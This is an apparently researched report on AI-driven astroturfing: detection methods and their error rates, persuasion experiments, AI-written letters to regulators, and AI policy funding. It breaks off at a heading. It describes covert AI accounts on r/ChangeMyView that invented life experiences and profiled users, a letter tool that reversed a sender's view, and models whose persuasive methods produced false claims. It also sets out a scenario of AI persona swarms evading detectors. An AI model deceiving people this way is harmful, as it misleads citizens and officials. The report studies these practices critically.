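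Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested detectors on AI-written campaigns in which they knew every participating channel. They collected posts from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app, during the 2025 conflicts in Gaza and Iran, then added invented campaigns of five to twenty channels to their copy of the data. A detector that looked for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign, but it did no better than chance when a language model had worded each post differently.

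A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better. It found every campaign that posted its message often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set it to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the genuine ones.

Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. For one, the same setting wrongly flagged 16.6% of the genuine channels. With ten campaign channels and up to 195 genuine ones, that means about eight correct flags and 32 wrong ones. Campaign channels made up about 5% of all channels in this test, and their share would probably be lower in most real searches.

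The errors fell unevenly across political groups. In that test, the detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Another detector, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the Iran–Israel war. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that channels relaying the same sources as one another are most at risk of being wrongly flagged. A platform that used such a detector to remove accounts automatically would silence some political communities more than others, and which ones would depend on the detector.

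They also ran the test in a simulation where language models played all the channels, including the supposedly genuine ones. Every detector failed because the simulated channels wrote such similar posts that the campaign did not stand out. By the researchers' measure, the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike than the real ones. Some of the supposedly genuine channels had also repeated the campaign's story, and the detector flagged several of those. All the simulated channels used the same model, so the result exaggerates what would happen among real people with different tools and opinions. Even so, genuine posts may come to look more coordinated as more people write with AI.

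### AI-text detectors

Another approach is to use AI-text detectors, which estimate from patterns in the writing whether a language model wrote a text. They got a bad reputation in 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts the experiment and cautions that its findings may not apply to current detectors.

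More recent tests show that the best detectors now make far fewer false accusations. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays from applicants to an American master's programme. Applicants in 2020, 2021 and 2022 wrote almost all of their essays before ChatGPT's release, so nearly any flag on those essays was a false positive. Both detectors could label an essay "mixed" as well as "AI", and the error rate depended heavily on whether "mixed" counted as a flag:

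| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one essay wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.1% or less | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The figures in the last column are higher because each applicant submitted several essays, and each essay was another chance for an error. Anyone who often writes to officials would likewise be more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. They warn that detectors tuned to make few false accusations may miss a lot of AI-written text.

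These results cover only two products and one kind of writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports tests of several detectors on academic texts from 2018 to 2022. Their false-positive rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100% on the same documents. Detectors that rely on how predictable each word is did worst, and they often mistook non-native academic writing for AI writing. A claim that "an AI detector" flagged a letter therefore means little unless readers know which detector was used, at what setting, and its error rate on similar letters.

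Detectors also often flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts that people had written and AI had then slightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the edited abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. A journal that bans AI assistance might count those flags as correct, but they are false alarms for an official who wants to know whether a citizen holds the view in a letter.

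Even a perfect AI-text detector would therefore be a poor test for astroturfing. It would miss the retired driver whom the union secretly paid if he wrote every word himself, and it could flag a union member who sincerely supported the rule but had asked a chatbot to tidy her grammar.

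## Does covert advocacy change people's opinions?

Fake supporters can shift opinions in experiments, but the best study of a real campaign found no measurable effect on its audience. Covert advocacy could work by convincing people with its argument, making a view look popular, or leaving people less sure of what they thought they knew. Only making a view look popular requires fake supporters, since a sponsor could make the same argument or raise the same doubts under its own name.

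### The argument itself

A short written argument can change people's opinions even without the appearance of popular support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Some then read a 200-word persuasive message written by a language model, while others discussed the issue with the model. Conversations with GPT-4o moved average agreement by 2.9 points (41%) more than its written message did, which implies that the message alone moved it by about 7 points.

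Hiding who is speaking may add little to an argument's effect. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) put people in small chat groups to discuss AI in healthcare. A bot joined some groups and raised points nobody had mentioned. In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot voiced about 10% more distinct arguments than the others. In the second, with 2,611 people, labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference.

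This is only indirect evidence about astroturfing. Vuk and colleagues counted the arguments people voiced but did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. An "AI" label might also put readers off less than a "paid for by the broadband industry" label. When the bot appeared as an ordinary participant, as an astroturfer would, it broadened what people said in the first experiment but not the second.

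### The appearance of wide support

Zerback and colleagues tested how fake comments affected 2,353 people on three subjects about which Russia has spread propaganda: the 2016 US election, the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England, and the use of poison gas in Syria. According to EU vs Disinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, participants saw invented Facebook news items attributed to a reliable outlet. Under each item were two user comments doubting that Russia, or in the last case the Syrian government, was responsible. The comments shifted readers' opinions and made readers less certain. A companion paper by Zerback and Töpfl found that a few such comments could change readers' idea of what the public thought, according to a summary by the University of Passau.

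The comments contained arguments and also gave an appearance of support, so either could have caused the change in opinion. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They showed 1,200 people sets of ten social media posts. For some participants, seven of the ten posts repeated a false claim from one of two 2020 campaigns, one about a stolen US election and the other about the Covid-19 pandemic. One group saw the claim in identical words each time, and another saw versions reworded by ChatGPT.

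The reworded posts raised people's estimates of how many others accepted the campaign's broad claim by 1.7 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 3.2. Identical posts raised them by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups could also be chance, so the experiment does not show that rewording works better than copying. Neither version changed participants' own beliefs overall, but most participants already rejected the claims, and a less familiar claim might have had more effect. In an exploratory analysis, the reworded posts increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats.

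People can therefore come to see a view as more popular without coming to believe it, at least after one sitting. Seeing identical posts also made people less willing to share one, but rewording the posts avoided that drop.

AI can also fake a whole discussion. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people real Reddit conversations beside AI-written ones on the same topic. Participants mistook the AI-written conversation for the human one 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The error rate was 44% for Llama 3 70B, the more convincing of the two models tested, both now well out of date. Participants knew that one conversation in each pair was fake, a warning that readers of a comment section don't get.

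### Doubt about what is known

A sponsor that cannot win an argument may still benefit if people think the question is open. An experiment published in 2011 used websites about global warming, a subject on which large polluters have a motive to set up front groups. People who used astroturf websites became less certain about the causes of warming and the human role in it than people who used grassroots websites. Because the comparison was with grassroots sites rather than no site, part of the gap may come from the grassroots sites making their readers more certain. The two kinds of site also argued for different things, so the result can't show how much of the effect came from the disguise.

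Zerback and colleagues found that just two comments caused the same loss of certainty, even among people they had warned. They tested three kinds of warning: a general warning that manipulation was coming, one that also refuted arguments the comments did not use, and one that refuted the exact arguments that followed. Only the third kind helped, and its protection had disappeared two weeks later.

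Other experiments with warnings had more hopeful results. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), explaining a misleading technique in advance, without mentioning the specific claims to come, cancelled the effect of climate misinformation on perceived scientific consensus. *Protecting Against Disinformation* (Boman, 2023), an experiment with 534 people, found that warning messages about an astroturf attack worked better than no response. However, no response is a weak comparison, and neither result shows that protection would last for months.

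### Why a real campaign can have no visible effect

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 presidential campaign and linked each person's survey answers to the posts that had appeared in their feed. From this they estimated that about 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the agency's fake accounts.

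That number makes the campaign sound more powerful than it was. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, most of whom needed no persuading to vote for Donald Trump, received about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month before the election, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

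Eady and colleagues then checked whether people who had received more Russian posts changed their minds more. On policy issues, the estimated relationship was about 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and none of the estimates showed a reliable shift towards Trump's positions. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A modest effect is still possible. If the standard deviation on a 100-point question were 25 points, for example, the limit would be 5 points, not far below the effect of a written message in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment.

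For voting, the estimated change in Trump's support was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even the upper end would be less than 0.2 points across the electorate if the posts influenced only Twitter users. The study is observational, and people who received many Russian posts differed from those who received few. It also covers only Twitter posts, not the agency's activity on Facebook or Russia's hacking.

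Open political advertising has similarly small effects. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted adverts moved opinions on immigration and LGBTQ policy by about 0.01 standard deviations.

These findings are compatible with the laboratory results because the two kinds of study average over different people. Suppose a fake comment shifts everyone who reads it by 5 points. In an experiment, every participant reads it, so the average shift is 5 points. If 2% of a platform's users read the comment, the average shift among all users is 0.1 points, which a survey of 1,500 people would almost certainly miss.

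People also pay a different kind of attention in experiments, where they have agreed to look, whereas an exposure in Eady and colleagues' data means only that a post appeared in someone's feed. Warnings against manipulation also seem to be less effective in feeds. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025) tested a warning about emotional language on 3,881 people across several studies. Earlier laboratory work had found such warnings useful, but this one did not reduce engagement with emotional posts in a realistic scrolling feed.

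Some laboratory results could underestimate the effect of covert advocacy. Dash and colleagues showed their posts in one session, while a real campaign may repeat a claim for months, and repetition affects belief more when it is spread out. A campaign aimed at a few officials would also avoid most of the dilution that comes with a mass audience.

### AI in conversation

A language model can argue with each reader individually, which once required a paid worker for every conversation. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The strongest models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

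Supplying information worked better than psychological technique. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to what the researchers knew about a person added less than half a point on average. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so some of the claims that changed people's minds were false.

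A covert campaign would not need a leading company's model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can run a model of that size on their own computer, where no AI company can see what they ask it to write.

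Those experiments compared models with one another, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | How much further AI shifted it (points) |
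|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. It narrowed the gap between them and the AI, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In a separate test of behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

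Most of the AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The slower version is the better guide to astroturfing, because an account that replied within a second and at six times the usual length would hardly pass for an ordinary citizen. An AI posing as a person would therefore lose much of its advantage, but it would still argue about as well as a coached champion, and one operator could run thousands of copies.

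### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI-written replies in real debates on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model ranked them, and an account published the top-ranked one after a random delay. For some replies, software first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. The accounts had instructions not to prioritise ethical considerations.

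The experiment had already finished when the researchers told the forum's moderators about it on 17 March 2025, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's chronology, although their summary says it was halted after an ethical backlash. The moderators told users on 26 April. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum banned undisclosed bots, and that the accounts had profiled them and posed as people with invented careers and traumas. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the preprint of the results was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

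Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and publicly reported totals for the AI accounts ranged from 6 to 12 per account. These awards show that some users credited a disguised AI with changing their minds, but not how much their opinions changed or how the accounts compared with human commenters. Critics also noted that the researchers could not be sure that the users interacting with the accounts were human.

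Reddit let the moderators release the AI comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. They found that 43% gave the writer an identity, such as a profession or nationality, and 46% mentioned the identity of the person being answered. About 65% cited personal experience, which was invented because a language model has no career or childhood. Only 4% cited formal credentials, which other users might have found easier to challenge.

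About 93% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the other person, and 73% conceded something or expressed agreement, so at least 65% did both. Three-quarters cited outside sources, whereas earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments contain no claim to authority.

That contrast is suggestive, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI comments with human replies in the same discussions. They also used a language model to label the comments and checked samples of its work by hand. They describe confirmation bias as especially prevalent among the mental shortcuts the comments exploited, though their own figure for it is only 24%. Because they measured tactics, their results cannot show which ones changed anyone's mind.

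### Posts that people scroll past

People on r/ChangeMyView had asked strangers to argue with them. Those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had signed up for a study, and they typically stayed in the conversation for several minutes. Both groups were more engaged than someone scrolling past a post from an unknown account. A post also cannot address a reader's objections as they come up, and it has room for only one or two facts, while a model in conversation can supply 25. The 9 to 12 points found in the experiments are therefore not a good estimate of the likely effect of a feed full of AI-written posts.

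For posts of that kind, the closest evidence is Dash and colleagues' experiment. Seven out of ten posts pushed the same claim, and overall belief did not change. Few real feeds would have so many posts pushing one claim. In this setting, AI makes it easy for a campaign to vary its posts, which may make one sponsor look like many people and hide the campaign from software that looks for identical text.

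A campaign could try to draw readers into conversation by replying to them until some reply back. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. The effect would depend on how many readers replied. If a persuasive account moved the people it talked with by 8 points, but only one reader in 200 replied, the average shift among readers would be 0.04 points. That response rate can't be estimated from the laboratory studies, because everyone in them had agreed to take part.

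## What has AI changed about public comments and letters to officials?

A sponsor that wants to stop a regulation may need to convince only a dozen board members. They rarely have polling on the question and judge public feeling partly from their mail. The most informative mail used to be a distinct letter in the sender's own words. Language models have made letters that look like this about as cheap to produce as preprinted cards.

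### What a personal letter used to show

In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, says government used to rely on "some friction, some effort, needed to demonstrate your opinion". If someone spent an evening writing about water heaters, the effort showed that they cared about the issue.

Suppose 300 residents of a county object to a rule strongly enough to spend an hour on a letter, and another 6,000 object mildly and would spend only two minutes on one. Officials would once have received 300 personal letters and up to 6,000 identical ones, and could see from the difference how strongly people felt. If the 6,000 now answer a few questions and have AI write a different letter for each of them, officials receive 6,300 letters that all seem to have taken effort. Nobody has lied or stolen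 a name, but officials can't tell that only 300 people feel strongly.

Variety was also evidence of independence, since twenty letters with different arguments probably came from twenty people who had thought about the matter separately. The net neutrality forgeries of 2017 showed that, before language models existed, a campaign could get millions of names cheaply, but writing a convincingly different comment for each name was expensive.

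Length has also become less useful for screening comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments in US federal proceedings related to AI, left out 10,452 comments of less than two pages because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely had much substance. Individuals had written about 80% of the excluded comments, and most of the rest were form comments. That cutoff may be reasonable for research on older comments. But a language model can write two pages as easily as half a page, so an agency that used the same cutoff today would discard short comments from real people and keep forgeries of two pages or more.

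Legislators were answering machine-written emails even before ChatGPT. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. The reply rate for the GPT-3 emails was less than two percentage points lower. A reply doesn't prove that anyone thought the email was genuine, since some offices answer everything. But GPT-3 was far weaker than the models available to campaigns now.

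### The South Coast air quality case

The best-known recent dispute concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters, from 30% in 2027 to 90% in 2036, and put fees on gas models. District staff had worked on the rules for nearly two years and estimated that they would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

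The rules drew tens of thousands of emails, while most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than half a dozen comments. More than 20,000 of the emails opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". On 6 June the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. The source of the emails became widely known only in February 2026, through a Los Angeles Times investigation that GovTech reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

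Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign, and his firm's link to Sempra does not show that Sempra did. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Klink said in a sponsored trade magazine article the previous August that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and that the platform "made the ultimate difference".

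CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the same magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If each message came from a different person, about one in 25 of those contacted took part. An anonymous website that lets residents search the comments, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, names a Sacramento firm, Swing Strategies, as another major bulk sender.

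District staff became suspicious. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several messages, apparently from different people, carried the same CiviClick address, although that might only reflect how the software delivers mail. The staff then asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorised the emails. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three said they knew nothing about them.

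### Why five replies cannot give a rate

The check can't show how many of the 20,000 emails were forged. Applying the rate among the five people who replied, three out of five, would give about 12,000 forgeries, but another 167 people didn't reply. The share of people contacted who were victims of forgery could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all 167 had really sent their letters, to almost 99%, if none of them had. Even if the five were a random sample of all the people named as senders, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

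The people who replied almost certainly were not a random sample. Someone alarmed to learn of a letter in their name has more reason to reply than someone who clicked a button to send one, which would make forgery look more common than it was. But a person who had never heard of the rules might take the district's message for spam and delete it. Some people who did take part may have forgotten doing so. The published accounts also don't explain how staff chose the 172 names. If staff started with the oddest emails, the sample would be even less representative. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion about the whole batch.

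The denials still matter because an agency should not get any letters from people who never agreed to send them. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four people on the list, and all four said they had sent nothing, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. Their answers make it harder to dismiss the first three people as forgetful, although the Sierra Club had a stake in what they said.

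CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate automated messages. Clevinger says the company used no AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools that personalise messages. According to QOSHE, a person answers questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and the software writes an email from the answers. CiviClick also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign.

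Critics have accused the campaign of forging consent and of writing letters with AI. Several people deny having sent their letters, which supports the first accusation but not the second, because a campaign can send a template in a stranger's name without using AI. No published evidence shows that AI wrote any of the letters, and the Los Angeles Times article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, despite the headline on the reprint.

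It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the vote. People inside the agency told the newspaper that they almost certainly had an influence. In *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, a writer who watched the meeting recalls many board members citing concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One member who voted no said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town".

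But nearly 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules, by Klink's count. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. The local US Attorney had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two different votes would have reversed the result, but nobody has shown that two members would have voted differently without the emails.

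In February 2026, campaigners asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. In March, 22 state and local officials made a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that month, and none appears to have produced findings since. The district was considering checking the senders more aggressively.

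The March request also covered the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators had received emails against similar rules through Speak4, another firm that advertises AI tools. Ten supposed senders said they had not written the emails. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, paid the software company that sent at least 85 of them. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in a quarter when it was campaigning against the rules. The council did not say what the money was for, so the donation doesn't prove that Chevron paid for the emails.

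Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as the senders had not sent them. They found out only because they wrote back, and few officials could do that for 20,000 messages.

### When the software changes the sender's mind

Forged names are an old problem, but in the summer of 2026 a letter campaign in California used an AI tool that reversed a real participant's opinion. Neighbors for Strong Communities, a recently created nonprofit, was collecting letters that urged the state's attorney general to drop an antitrust lawsuit against the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Rachel Antell, an archival film producer, submitted a statement against the merger through the group's website. The AI tool turned it into a letter of support and invented a backstory for her, according to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer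 Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026).

The group's spokesman, Tanner Kelly, also founded Influent, the company that supplied the software. He told Antell that her experience had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and that the group had strengthened its safeguards (Antell, 2026, *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*). He also said that thousands of real Californians had taken part, and pointed out that Antell had knowingly given a contrary answer to an advocacy campaign to see what would happen. Antell agrees that she understood what the campaign was. When she returned to the site, the survey had closed.

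One reversed letter could be a software error, as the group says. Antell asked the group to check earlier letters and warn other participants, but it had posted no warning when she wrote in September. The group does not disclose its donors, though it denies that Paramount funds it directly.

Its earlier campaign in Tennessee is easier to trace to a company. In July 2026, residents of Knox County received texts asking them to support licence-plate cameras made by Flock, a surveillance company. The text to one resident, Ashley Smith, revealed little about the campaign's origins, and she noticed that the website would draft an email for her only if she said she supported the cameras. In *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, an article in The Intercept, Sledge (2026) found that the campaign was a partnership between Flock and the nonprofit. The nonprofit says it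 designed and ran the outreach independently.

Offering a draft only to supporters is normal, and unions do it too. But officials who received the Knox County emails would have needed to know about Flock's role to take into account that opponents weren't given a draft. The county commission voted in August to cancel the Flock contract anyway, so a campaign with AI-drafted letters can fail.

Antell's case exposes a weakness in the usual test for forgery, which is to ask people whether they sent a message. Someone in her position who had not read the draft closely could honestly say yes. The common tests give different answers for different kinds of letter:

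| How the letter came about | Would an AI-text detector flag it? | Would the named person say they sent it? | Does the person hold the view in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident writes it alone | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| A resident asks AI to draft it, then approves it | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| A campaign puts a stranger's name on a human-written template | Rarely | No | Unknown |
| Software reverses what a resident typed | Probably | Possibly | No |

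Only the last column shows whether a letter is evidence of support, and neither test measures it directly.

### How much official mail does AI write?

Public reports of AI-assisted campaigns are increasing. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report from June that energy projects and green regulations had drawn many comments, often produced with automation and AI. These reports cover disputes that journalists were already following, so they cannot show what is typical.

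A count of ordinary FCC proceedings found very little AI writing. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes running all 144 comments from two proceedings, one on telephone networks and one on satellites, through the AI detector Pangram. Pangram classed 131 (91%) as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. The institute acknowledges that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the post announcing these results.

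The remaining 11 filings had traces of AI. One came from Embratel TVSAT, a satellite company, and ran to 17 overlapping sections. The first seven, on subjects such as foreign ownership, scored below 4% for AI assistance, while a later list of proposals on reporting satellite positions scored 79%. The company's lawyers probably wrote the core of the argument and used AI for more routine parts. Some of the fainter traces may be errors. Isley and colleagues tested Pangram on human-written admissions essays. At the error rate they found, counting every "mixed" result as a flag, Pangram would wrongly flag two to four filings out of 144.

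Forged public support is unlikely to appear in low-volume proceedings like these. The filers were mostly companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, and the agency weighs their legal and technical arguments, not the number of people on each side. A sponsor would gain little by submitting comments from 500 fake citizens in a dispute over satellite spacing. The institute acknowledges that AI is more likely to appear where a large volume of comments can simulate grassroots support. Its result is good evidence that AI has not taken over routine regulatory filings, but it is almost no help in judging cases like South Coast.

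AI writing is common and growing across the wider web. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used a version of Pangram to check almost half a million English-language pages. In July 2026, 10% of a random sample showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate was around 1% on government sites and about ten times that on commercial sites.

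The detector also flagged about 1% of commercial pages from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, so roughly one percentage point of any recent figure may be error. The government figure is especially uncertain because it is based on about five flagged pages out of 669 in the January 2026 sample. It also covers what governments publish, and most letters to officials never appear as webpages.

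Pew's researchers checked a subset of pages with a stronger commercial version of the detector, and the two versions agreed on 96% of them. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because both versions class most pages as human and would have agreed about 90% of the time by chance. Pew therefore warns against treating the result for any single page as definitive. An official deciding whether to discard a resident's letter should be at least as cautious.

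### Help for people who would not have written

Many people who use AI to write to officials have something to say but find it hard to put in writing. In *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026), participants drafted public comments with and without a language model. At every level of education, the model made writing significantly easier, and raters judged the AI-assisted comments to be of higher quality. This could help people whose comments officials might otherwise dismiss as badly written.

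However, the model did not help participants understand the policy, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. Officials can therefore infer less than before from a well-written comment about whether its author understood the rule. This is a drawback of letting more people take part, and it arises from honest use of AI. Excluding these users' comments would make good writing a better sign of understanding again, but mainly by restoring the advantage of people who write well.

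AI drafts may also lack the specialised knowledge and specific suggestions that make comments useful. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026 and estimated that about 30% of commenters bring specialised knowledge. Where a comment concerned a provision that the agency later modified, the final rule directly took up the comment's wording in 11% of cases, rising to 26% for provisions the agency added. These figures show that specific suggestions can reach the final text, but they don't give the odds for a typical comment, because agencies left most proposed provisions in the matched rules either unchanged or out of the final version.

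Spangher and colleagues then asked language models to comment on proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched points people had made. The models criticised proposals in general terms, with fewer citations and little of the first-hand experience that people offered. Most models also leaned towards the government's perspective and agreed least with labour unions. Telling a model to adopt a persona did not remove this skew.

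In this test, no citizen supplied the facts. A nurse who tells a chatbot how a staffing rule would affect her ward can get a letter that includes those facts. If she asks only for a letter opposing the rule, she will probably get general objections the agency has seen before, and the letter will leave out what she knows about her ward.

Spangher and colleagues note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse public comments. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that the federal comment process may be wrong to treat written words as a sign of intellectual engagement when models can read, summarise and draft so easily. One model could write an objection and another could summarise and answer it without anyone on either side thinking about it.

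### False people with a past

A single forged letter is fairly easy to expose, because someone can ask the person named on it whether they wrote it. Teams of AI agents could instead pose as invented citizens for years. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

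Suppose a sponsor expects a vote on a power station in two years. Its AI agents could create forty fake residents of the town and have them discuss football and potholes in local online groups, occasionally disagreeing with one another. As the vote approached, the agents would use a few of these identities to write letters expressing concern about electricity prices. An official who looked up one of the letter writers would find what appeared to be an ordinary neighbour with a long history of posts. Real residents might join in, and their sincere letters would make the campaign harder to recognise.

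Schroeder and colleagues argue that such a chorus would destroy the independence that makes many voices better evidence than one. It could also defeat detectors that look for accounts behaving too much alike. They say these harms depend partly on how platforms are designed and what they reward, and that AI tools could broaden participation if people used them openly and without impersonating anyone. As far as the published evidence shows, neither the South Coast emails nor the Neighbors for Strong Communities letters involved personas of this kind, and both campaigns needed only names and messages.

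*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI's largest political effects will come from making monitoring and content production easier, especially for groups with few resources, and from state control over AI development. This is more reassuring about public opinion than about letters to officials, since easily produced messages often persuade nobody. A forged letter can work without persuading any citizen, as long as an official counts it.

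## Who has paid for advocacy about AI policy without saying so?

In the United States, many companies and investors legally spend large sums in their own names to shape AI policy, often through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, but must report their donors. AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on the 2026 congressional races by June of that year, according to the NPR report *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public).

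One network, Leading the Future, had spent $23.5 million by then. It wants national AI rules instead of laws that vary by state. Its main funders are Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The opposing Public First network, which favours stronger safeguards, had spent $16.6 million. In February, OpenAI's rival Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit in that network. In one Manhattan primary, groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic together spent more than $15 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-sponsored New York's AI safety law.

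A disclosed donor such as Brockman is named in a public filing. An undisclosed donor gives to a group that campaigns under its own name but keeps its funders private, so the audience knows who is speaking but not who paid. When the speaker is hidden, the audience is also mistaken about the speaker, because a post that seems spontaneous comes from someone under contract or a reporter doesn't exist.

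### Groups with private donors

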